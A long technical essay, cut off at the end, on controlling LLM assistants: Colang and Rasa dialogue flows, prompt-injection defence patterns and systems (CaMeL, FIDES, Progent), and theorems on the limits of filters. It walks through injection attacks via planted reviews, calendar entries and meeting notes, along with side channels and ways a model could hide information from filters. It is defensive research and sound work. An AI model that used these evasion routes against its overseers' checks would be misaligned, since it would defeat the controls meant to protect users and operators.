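This could work well for the shop. A customer's request to swap her lamp for a blue one doesn't match the refund flow, but the model is given that flow and may start by asking for the order number. In the sample conversation that NVIDIA uses to explain the process, a user asks how many people were unemployed in March. No flow covers the question, so the model labels it, decides to answer it and writes the answer from a retrieved passage.

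The model has the same freedom with the election question. It might label the question "ask about voting", find no matching flow, and choose whether to answer or decline. In effect, the flow for this part of the application is again described only in the prompt.

The application can also fail to match a request that the developer did plan for. If the model labels a customer's message "return item" and the flow expects "request refund", an exact comparison fails and the refund flow doesn't start. Rebedea and colleagues found that some models, including gpt-3.5-turbo, produce a wide variety of labels. For these models, they recommend accepting labels that are similar to the expected one.

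The model's next step may be an action as well as a message. If the shop has separate functions for checking the date and paying, and both appear in the example flows, the model might pay without checking the date. Putting the date check inside the payment function is safer.

The developer can narrow the gap by writing flows for forbidden topics. A flow for political questions might have "inform cannot answer" as its next step, and the model then writes a polite refusal. But the developer has to think of each topic, and there are more than anyone can list.

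Another setting, in NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config*, labels messages only by their similarity to examples, without calling the model. If no example is similar enough, the program applies a fallback label the developer has chosen, such as "off topic", and the shop can write a flow for that label. This has the same threshold problem as filtering, because an unusually worded refund request may also fall below the required similarity and get the off-topic reply.

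### What Colang 2 changed

In Colang 1.0, the program automatically starts using the model to guide the conversation as soon as a developer defines one kind of user message. In Colang 2.0, according to NVIDIA's *What's Changed*, the developer has to switch this on explicitly and also activate each flow.

NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* describes a small greeting assistant. With the model switched off, the assistant greets a user who types exactly "hi" or "hello" and responds to nothing else. After the developer adds a line that activates "llm continuation", the assistant also recognises "hello there!" as a greeting. But when the user asks "how are you?", for which there is no flow, the model makes up an answer. That one line lets the model both recognise different phrasings and continue the conversation when no flow applies.

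A developer who wants only the first of these can activate smaller pieces separately. The reference page for these pieces, which is also called NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, has examples with quite different results for unexpected messages:

- With recognition on and continuation off, an assistant that only has a flow for goodbyes answers "ok I'll leave" with a farewell, and doesn't reply at all to "what can you do for me".
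- With both on, and a flow that refuses insults and political questions, the assistant gives a fixed refusal to "what party should I vote for". It answers a request for a joke with a joke.
- With recognition on, the developer's own code can wait for any message that no flow has handled and respond to it.

The shop would probably want the last of these. Its code could answer every unhandled message with the sentence "I can help with orders, deliveries and refunds." The election question and any other off-topic message would then get this sentence, unless the model mistook the message for one that has a flow. NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop* builds a loop of this kind, but uses the model to generate the response.

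Colang 2.0 also lets the model write missing parts of a program. If the code calls for a step such as "bot ask about hobbies" and nobody has defined it, the continuation feature can have the model create that step while the application is running. This is convenient for a prototype, but in a refund procedure a misspelt name could lead the model to improvise a step where the programmer expected an error message.

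These changes make the developer's choice more visible, but many applications will not have them. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still lists version 2.0 as a beta and 1.0 as the default, and notes that the new version can't yet fully use the toolkit's library of ready-made checks.

### Rasa's commands

The company behind the older Rasa toolkit has since redesigned it around language models. Bocklisch and colleagues still use code to run the business procedure, but they replaced the intent classifier. They found that a list of intents gets hard to maintain when it reaches several hundred, and that customers often describe a situation instead of naming a task. "I lost my wallet" could mean that someone wants to block a card or to replace it. Most classifiers also read each message by itself, so they give "yes" the same label whatever the question was.

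In the new design, the model reads the whole conversation, the list of flows and the information that the current flow still needs. It doesn't answer the customer. It produces a short list of commands, usually one to three, from a set of seven:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| StartFlow | Starts a named flow |
| CancelFlow | Cancels the current flow |
| SetSlot | Fills in a piece of information, called a slot |
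| Clarify | Asks which of several flows the customer means |
| KnowledgeAnswer | Looks for an answer in the company's documents |
| ChitChat | Handles small talk |
| HumanHandoff | Passes the conversation to a person |

The dialogue manager, which is ordinary code, checks the commands and carries them out. Then it runs the current flow until it needs something else from the customer.

Suppose the customer writes "the lamp from order 4417 isn't really me, can you take it back?" The model produces `StartFlow(refund)` and `SetSlot(order_number, 4417)`. The code skips the question about the order number, looks up the order and refuses the refund because 60 days have passed. If she replies that she meant order 4471, the model only has to produce `SetSlot(order_number, 4471)`, and ready-made code handles the correction.

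Because the model can choose commands based on context, it can handle answers that are hard to classify. When an assistant asks whether a traveller is flying economy and he replies "sadly", the model can fill the slot with "true". If a bank customer types only "card", the model can use the Clarify command to have the application ask whether she wants to freeze, unfreeze or cancel her card.

Customers also interrupt themselves, so the dialogue manager keeps a stack, a list in which the newest flow is on top and runs first. If the customer asks about delivery to Ireland halfway through her refund, the code puts that question on top of the stack, answers it, and resumes the refund where it left off.

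The model's commands can add a flow to the stack and fill slots, but they can't directly remove or rewrite a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that this eliminates the possibility of a malicious user overriding the business logic through prompt injection. That is true of the steps in a flow. For example, no command skips the date check in the refund flow. But the model still picks the flow and supplies the values it uses. If the shop had a slot for the purchase date and let the model fill it from the conversation, a customer could get a late refund by lying about the date, without attacking the model. Goerz (2025), in *Behind the Release Notes*, describes Rasa's remedy, "controlled slots", which only code or a button can fill.

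In the paper's example of a money transfer, the last slot before payment records whether the customer has confirmed, and even this depends on how the model interprets her reply. A confirmation button would leave less room for error.

When there are too many flows to describe in the prompt, the system first selects the ones most similar to the customer's message. If it leaves out the right flow, the model can't choose it. In the paper's experiments, the right flow was always among the top 20.

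Bocklisch and colleagues compared the new design, with GPT-4 as the model, against an intent-based assistant for the same bank account. The new assistant passed 68 of 71 test conversations and the old one passed 34. The new one also took fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 against 1,713. The developers used the same 71 conversations as a guide when they built both assistants, so the choice of tests favours neither design, but the pass rates are higher than they would be on unseen conversations. The tests cover corrections, interruptions and changes of mind, but not how well either assistant handles different phrasings of the same request. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Rasa says its system also works with specially trained models as small as 8 billion parameters.

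### Pre-written replies

Rasa's assistants still send pre-written templates by default. For the late refund, the shop could write "We can't refund this order because you bought it more than 30 days ago." Every customer in that situation gets the same sentence, and the model can't reword it into a promise of a refund. NeMo Guardrails can work the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, it uses the developer's pre-written message for a step if there is one, and otherwise asks the model to write one.

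The shop's lawyer could read every template before the assistant goes live, which no one can do for the replies a model might write. But a template with gaps can include text that the customer typed. In one of the Rasa test conversations, the assistant asks the customer to confirm that she wants to transfer $100 to John, and she typed "John" herself. Someone could type an insult there instead and publish a screenshot of the bank's assistant repeating it. The shop can avoid this by accepting only digits as an order number and taking the product's name from its own records.

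The developer can supply a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that," for requests that no flow covers. The customer who asks about the election would get this reply if the model correctly classified her question as out of scope. If the model classified it as small talk and issued the ChitChat command, she would get whatever the developer had attached to that command. A mistake by the model can get her the wrong reply, but the model can't give her an opinion about a political party as long as every reply is a template.

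Templates can sound stilted, and a bare refusal doesn't show the customer that the assistant understood her. Rasa therefore offers an optional component that uses a model to rephrase the templates. In the paper's example, a customer wants to add her partner to her credit card, and the component changes the general apology to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card." Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that the new version may not keep the exact meaning. A refusal could become "we can't refund this yet", which would invite the customer to try again later. Developers can turn rephrasing on for specific messages only, so the shop could use it for greetings but not for messages about money.

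KnowledgeAnswer is another exception. The application can show the customer the passages it finds, or it can give them to a model that writes an answer. If the shop uses a model to answer questions about delivery, the model words those replies freely, even though the refund flow uses only templates.

### Handing part of a flow to the model

A strict flow works better for processing a refund than for helping a customer choose a lamp. The customer may compare several lamps, change her mind and ask about bulbs in between, and no programmer could write out every path the conversation might take.

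In October 2025, Rasa added a beta feature for these cases that lets a flow hand the conversation to an agent. Goerz describes two versions. In one, the developer sets an exit condition, such as the customer having chosen an appointment, and the flow resumes when that condition is met. In the other, the agent determines when it has finished. Rasa's change log includes a bug fix for these agents from August 2026, so they are still part of the product.

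While an application is running an agent, the application can produce any reply the agent's model can write. This weakens the claim in Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding* that the system cannot "generate responses beyond what has already been designed".

The shop could let an agent help the customer choose a replacement lamp, and then have code handle the exchange and the payment. The agent can fill slots that later steps use, so the developer would have to decide carefully which ones to leave to it. The agent can reasonably record which lamp the customer chose, but the code should get the price from the shop's catalogue.

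## How an application can control the model's actions and data

Suppose the agent that helps the shop's customers choose a replacement lamp can read product reviews, look up past orders and send emails. Text planted in a review might get the agent to email a customer's address and order history to a stranger. The refund flow doesn't prevent this, because the model chooses the agent's tool calls.

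An attacker can still influence a flow whose sequence of steps is fixed. For example, if the flow always ends by sending one email, the model may copy the recipient's address from text the attacker wrote. Once the model reads outside text and calls tools, the application therefore has to control which tools the model can still call and where the values in each call come from.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six design patterns on one principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that harms the application or its surroundings. The principle also covers the model's replies, because a link in a reply can leak private data and another model may later read the reply as input. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with the current kind of language model, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

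### Choosing the actions before reading

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses one or more actions from a fixed list based on the user's message, and never sees the results. Rasa's command design is similar. A support chatbot's list might include fetching a link to the customer's last order and directing her to the password settings. Text planted in a review can't affect which actions the model chooses, because it doesn't read reviews. A hostile customer can still trigger anything on the list, so every action has to be safe for any customer to request.

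This suits a support desk with a modest number of routine requests, but works much less well for open-ended work. Programmers building an assistant that finds and sorts files, for example, would have to write every kind of search in advance, which loses most of the benefit of using a language model.

The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read the results of its actions, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls:

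1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the body still to be written.

An attacker who can add an event to her calendar can plant text in it. That text can't add a third call, and it can't change the recipient because the plan already contains the address. But it can change the body of the email in any way, so John might receive a false schedule or a request to approve a payment.

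The pattern works well for email and calendar assistants, since the right sequence of actions seldom depends on what the emails say. But some plans have to leave more details undecided. If the user asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, it has to work out who they are from her emails and meetings. Text planted there may then influence who receives the message as well as what it says.

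### Keeping the reading away from the tools

A developer can also have models without tools read the documents. In the map-reduce pattern, the application starts a separate model for each document and accepts only a narrow kind of answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that doesn't see the documents, then combines the answers.

For example, a user might want an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks whether each file contains an invoice, and the final step sends the files marked "yes". Text planted in a file can cause that file to be wrongly marked, but the attacker could achieve the same by writing a fake invoice. The planted text can't make the assistant search for other files or send them elsewhere.

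The shop could handle product reviews this way. Each isolated model would record whether a review describes the lamp as cheap, easy to assemble or attractive, and code would count the results. Dishonest reviewers could praise one lamp in every category, as they already can, but couldn't change how the application treats other lamps. The customer would learn only about categories someone chose beforehand. The pattern also suits CV screening, where it stops one applicant's CV from lowering the others' scores.

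*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no access to tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents. The code inserts the contents when it runs the tool call.

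Here an attacker can't change the plan but can still influence the contents of the variables. If the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, text planted in that email may cause the draft to include private information the model was shown, or new planted text aimed at the recipient's assistant.

This division suits assistants that handle email or bookings, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply it to coding assistants. In their coding example, the quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with each name limited to perhaps 30 characters. The list leaves little room for instructions, but the coding assistant loses the explanations and examples that made the documentation useful.

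### When the customer is the attacker

Isolating reviews and emails doesn't help if the customer is hostile, because she writes the request that the model plans from. The context-minimisation pattern limits what she can do by removing her request from the model's context before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a dealer's chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to make it offer a large discount. The model first turns her message into a database query for the latest offers. The application runs the query and deletes her message from the text it will give the model. The model then writes the quote from the offers alone, so her attempt to get a discount no longer influences the wording.

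She can still influence the query, which matters if the query can contain free text. In another of their case studies, a patient describes his symptoms and a model summarises them for a doctor or a medical database. Even if the developer deletes the patient's message, an attack may survive in the summary. The developer can also delete the summary before the model writes the reply, or restrict the summary to a form with fixed choices.

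The pattern suits applications that answer from trusted documents, such as a chatbot that quotes medication leaflets. If the application displays only passages from the leaflet, a hostile user can't make it invent medical advice, but may still get it to leave out a relevant passage, such as a warning about who shouldn't take the drug. The replies are also less responsive to the question, because the model writing them doesn't receive the user's wording.

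### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program before it reads any untrusted text. The program can include conditions and call isolated models to read that text. As with a simpler plan, planted text can change the data passing through the program but not the program itself. For example, a booking assistant could write a program that collects hotel descriptions, has an isolated model rate each one and books the hotel with the highest rating. A dishonest hotel might raise its own rating with text planted in its description, but it couldn't add a step that sends the guest's details elsewhere.

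CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds checks on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that its developers had found a weakness in his own two-model design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In outline, the program would be:

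```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_isolated_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name = ask_isolated_model("Find the document's name", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An attacker who can write in the notes can change the address that the isolated model returns. The program then runs as planned and sends the document to the attacker.

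CaMeL runs the program with its own interpreter, which accepts only a restricted version of Python. For each value, the interpreter records its source and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these records capabilities. Because `address` comes from `notes`, which an attacker may have altered, the interpreter doesn't treat it as trusted. A policy for `send_email` can allow the call if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise have the application ask her to approve it. The record of permitted readers can also prevent the program from sending Bob a document he isn't allowed to see.

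The planning model receives only the user's request, never the notes or the document. Willison sees a privacy benefit in this, because a company could rent a powerful model for planning and use a small one on the user's computer to read her files.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, though, and when policies are strict, users again tire of approval requests and approve some they shouldn't. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have fully solved prompt injection.

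They tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, and the attacker plants text in material that the assistant reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded.

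*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with the protection as without it. At those rates, a task that needed 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens without the protection would need about 28,200 and 2,730 with it.

Other researchers have found a loss much larger than seven percentage points. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which CaMeL again stopped every attack but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present. Progent, described below, completed 59. The developers of a competing system ran the test and had to adapt CaMeL's published code to do so, so the result is weak evidence of how well CaMeL works when its own developers set it up. But it suggests that a company installing CaMeL shouldn't expect it to complete 77% of tasks.

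Tool documentation affects how many tasks CaMeL completes. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks, and that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include these. The paper describes adding them as a modest job that a developer does once.

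Planning in advance also gets harder as the environment becomes less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer. Their plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Each plan needs a branch for every situation the agent may meet, because the planning model can't revise the plan after looking at the screen.

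Checking values at each tool call also misses some leaks. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system. A side channel reveals information through a program's behaviour rather than the data it sends. Suppose a program emails a supplier only if a customer's order contains a certain lamp. Even if the email contains nothing private, the supplier can infer from its arrival that the customer ordered the lamp.

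*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes two further kinds of leak. If a program fails only when a secret value meets some condition, anyone who notices the failure learns one bit about the secret. The time a program takes can also reveal information about the secret. Developers can reduce these leaks by making the program handle success and failure the same way and run its tool calls on a fixed schedule.

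### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from, but its model can choose the next tool call after each result instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other listing who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

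When the application combines data, it also combines the labels. The result is trusted only if everything that went into it was trusted. For two pieces of data x and y, the permitted readers are those on both lists:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the customer and the shop's staff may read an order, while the staff and a supplier may read a delivery contract. Only the staff may then read an email that draws on both.

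Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential call may proceed only if the model chose it, and all its arguments, on the basis of trusted data.
- A call may send data only to people on that data's list of permitted readers.

The list of readers keeps private data from reaching outsiders, but it doesn't stop planted text from triggering a call. Developers can also relax the trust requirement for particular arguments. For an email, they might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body. Planted text could then alter the body, as in the calendar example, but not the recipient.

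If FIDES only applied these labels to an ordinary agent, the agent could soon do little. Everything in the conversation may influence the model's next choice, so a single untrusted email would make all later calls untrusted. FIDES avoids this by moving the email's text into a variable before the model sees it. It hides only data that would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, so the model may still see an email's date when its subject and body are hidden.

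Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. A user may ask the assistant to read her three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. The model fetches the emails, and their text goes into variables.
2. The model has an isolated model check for a meeting request, with only yes or no as possible answers.
3. The planning model reads the answer.
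4. If it is yes, an isolated model extracts the date, time and guests into another variable.
5. The planning model creates the event from that variable without reading it.

The yes-or-no answer is untrusted, but one bit is too little to contain an instruction. FIDES therefore includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text. Planted text could still cause a false "yes" and a bogus meeting.

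Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They left out the restricted answers, which most of the tasks don't need. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks, while FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

The count of zero depends on how the researchers scored attacks and labelled data. Three attacks succeeded under AgentDojo's own scoring, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. The researchers don't count attacks that only change text, or actions that the policy permits. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop can't label its data this way, because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will plant text. If it labels a field as trusted by mistake, the checks won't stop an attack through that field. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version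 of FIDES treats data as trusted when a developer forgets to label it.

Without any attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

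Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks and 84% for the unprotected one. Hiding untrusted text in variables therefore recovered only a small part of the drop in task completion caused by the checks. Some failures occurred because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

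A better model can't recover the tasks that FIDES blocks by design. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is hard to distinguish from obeying planted text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current benchmarks for having few tasks in which the agent's next step depends on something it reads. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as this type, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. A company whose agent mostly acts on incoming messages should expect results closer to those for banking and Slack.

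FIDES doesn't prevent side channels either. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, or how long it takes, may infer something about private data. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read any private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

### Progent: written rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools, so developers can add it without redesigning the agent. The check compares the name and arguments of every tool call with a list of rules, but it doesn't track data through the application. A rule for the shop might allow `send_email` only when the recipient is the logged-in customer's address. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call,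 it returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try another way of completing the task.

Different tasks need different permissions, so a language model writes the initial rules from the user's request. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
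2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post to Slack.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to her.
4. One of the recent emails contains planted text, which may lead the model to propose allowing the agent to email a stranger.

Progent applies a change automatically only if it grants no new permission. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, the new rules P′ must satisfy:

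A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones wouldn't. If there is one, the change needs approval. In the example, the proposals in steps 2 and 4 need approval, but the one in step 3 doesn't. The solver can't distinguish the permission that Alice's email legitimately requires from the one that the attacker wants, so a person or a fixed setting has to do that.

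On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues also measured a large reduction with a small open model. In the original GPT-4o test, the system approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% depended on the rule-writing model rarely proposing permissions an attacker could use. With the initial rules fixed, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission, it was 0%. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval, so such reviews might be practical for sensitive work.

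On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, Progent lowered the rate of successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. The researchers then lowered the rate to 0% by writing rules by hand, using their knowledge of which tools were legitimate. A shop that knows its own tools could write similar rules.

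Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted tool calls. If the agent is allowed to recommend any lamp in the catalogue, a planted review can still steer it towards the attacker's lamp. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user, so it wouldn't stop the agent from promising a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

Like CaMeL and FIDES, Progent treats the user's request as trustworthy. That makes sense for a personal assistant, whose owner gains nothing by attacking it. But a customer might get a free lamp by attacking the shop's assistant, and if a model wrote the refund rules from her message, she could influence them. Progent lets a company add fixed rules that take priority over the generated ones. The shop could use one to forbid refunds above its ceiling, since the amount is an argument of the refund function. The function should still check the 30-day limit itself,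 because the purchase date isn't one of its arguments.

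## What each approach can guarantee in principle

A guarantee covers every possible input, including those nobody has tried, as long as certain assumptions hold. For example, if the shop's payment function rejects every refund above £100, no wording will get a customer more than £100 in one payment. A guard model that blocked every abusive message in a test could still miss the next one.

### The case against relying on filters

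The usual argument that filters can't give a guarantee goes like this:

1. What the developer wants to forbid is a meaning or a use, not a particular string of characters.
2. A filter learns to recognise that meaning from samples.
3. An adversary can search for texts that the filter misjudges.
4. So the developer can't be sure that nothing forbidden gets through.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They call filters "fundamentally heuristic", though they accept that a filter makes an attack harder, since the attacker must deceive both the model and the filter.

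Some rules do concern strings, and the shop could use one to block every reply that contains any of 500 banned phrases. A simple program can check that rule without error in one pass through the text, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Such a rule can also use a little context, such as by blocking "kill" unless "the lights" comes next. But the list only approximates what the shop cares about, because a reply can disparage its lamps in words that aren't on it.

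Other harms depend on what the reader does with the text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes users who collect acceptable replies in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect this. The user has to know how the parts fit together, so the risk varies a lot between topics.

Some guard models apply a policy written by the developer instead of learning from samples what to forbid. But they still learned to interpret language from samples, and nobody can prove how they will classify a sentence unlike any they were trained on. Testing can't provide that proof either. A filter that makes no mistakes on 1,000 test messages could still have a true error rate of about 0.3% on similar messages, and the result may not carry over to messages of a different kind.

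Not every application has an adversary searching for the filter's mistakes. Amer and colleagues show that without one, a filter's average error can in principle be arbitrarily small. For any pattern of ordinary use, a finite list of replies covers all but a tiny share of what the model will write. A filter that passes only the acceptable replies on that list lets nothing forbidden through and rarely blocks anything acceptable. Nobody could compile such a list for a general chatbot, but its existence means that impossibility theorems don't imply a high error rate in ordinary use.

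An adversary changes the calculation. Let α be the share of messages that come from an attacker, σ the probability that such a message gets a forbidden reply past the filter, and λ the smallest loss from such a reply. Then:

expected loss per message ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs the shop at least £200. The expected loss is at least £0.01 per message, or £1,000 for every 100,000 messages, even if the filter never makes a mistake with honest customers.

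Attackers can also try again. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who learns from each failure would probably need fewer attempts.

So the argument holds for any filter that judges meaning and passes whatever it doesn't recognise as forbidden, but it doesn't show that such filters are useless. Narisetty and colleagues argue that filters offer no guarantee, but they reject the claim that filters always fail.

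### Limits that a better filter can't remove

For some policies, no error-free filter can exist. A policy is decidable if some program always finishes and correctly classifies every text as allowed or forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

An error-free filter would be a program that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have one. Any filter for such a policy, including a guard model, must make infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could fix a finite number with a list of corrections and get an error-free filter. If the filter blocks everything forbidden, it must therefore also block infinitely many acceptable texts.

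Glukhov and colleagues had earlier shown that some realistic-sounding policies are undecidable. They consider a filter that must judge code by what it does, and they apply Rice's theorem (1953), under which no program can determine, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program that does a long calculation and then deletes the user's files is harmful only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine this for every calculation.

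The shop can avoid this problem by blocking all code, since its customers don't need any. A coding assistant can't.

These theorems assume texts of unlimited length and computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, but they cite the long struggle to detect malicious software as a sign that the practical problem is hard too. If replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an error-free filter exists in principle as a table listing the correct verdict for each reply. With 100,000 possible tokens and replies of 500 tokens, the table would have about 10²⁵⁰⁰ entries. The theorems don't rule out a much shorter program that gives the same verdicts.

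Undecidability results also have little bearing on a furniture shop's policy of "stay on the subject of furniture". They concern policies that are defined precisely but that no program can apply in every case. The shop's policy is too vague to settle what counts as an error, so no filter for it can be error-free. Two of the shop's managers might disagree, for example, about whether a question on wiring a lamp is on topic.

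Glukhov and colleagues prove a second result that does cover replies of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its reply that a user describes.
- A transformed reply counts as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the user can reverse the transformation.
- The filter reads only the reply and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

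Under these assumptions, the filter must either pass every reply or block every reply. For any acceptable reply and any forbidden one, some reversible rule turns the forbidden one into the acceptable one. The user might know that rule, so the filter can't treat the acceptable reply as safe.

The result depends heavily on what the filter is required to do. Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text, though tools that run code would help. As models improve, they come closer to meeting the first assumption, so this limit becomes more relevant. The proof doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the reply, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, or methods that use the model's internal activations, such as Anthropic's probe, though both can still make errors.

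### Filters with less computing power than the model

Computability theorems don't account for limits on computing resources. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that must run much faster than the model they protect. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there could be a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

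The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of step-by-step computation to solve. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, and the solver must find:

r^(2^t) mod n

Someone who knows the primes can solve the puzzle with a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't make this faster. If t is large enough, the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the model can act on information that the filter can't recover.

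Ball and colleagues defend their assumption that the filter is weaker than the model by arguing that a company with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model. This is reasonable for most products, but a company might well pay for a second capable model as a check where mistakes are very dangerous. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for cases where the model uses encryption to cooperate with the attacker. Every filter that runs in a practical amount of time then fails, even if it is more powerful than the model.

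They prove that there could be a model and a standard of harm for which no practical output filter can separate harmful replies from harmless ones. This matters only where harm is hard to recognise, because they note that output filtering is trivial otherwise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients, which is much harder to spot than an insult to a customer.

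These theorems all show that such a model could exist, but not that any particular product has this weakness. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports finding the predicted weakness in deployed systems without changing their models, so the concern isn't purely theoretical. Still, Ball and colleagues prove only that no fast input filter can protect every possible model, which is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside the model can't make it safe.

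Some impossibility results concern a different kind of defence altogether. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study components that rewrite every prompt before the model reads it. They prove that such a component can't do all of the following:

- give similar rewrites to similar prompts;
- leave safe prompts unchanged;
- make every result safe.

Suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The component leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in its rewrite, the component must also leave a prompt that scores exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

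A prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe may not matter much. Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply near the boundary to prove that clearly unsafe prompts get through too. They state that their results don't cover blocklists, classifiers that reject messages, or output filters, so the theorem doesn't apply to most of the filters developers use.

### Why a fixed list of outputs gives a guarantee

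The argument for flow control doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Let R be the set of replies and actions that the application's code can produce. If the model can only select from R, then for every message u:

output(u) ∈ R

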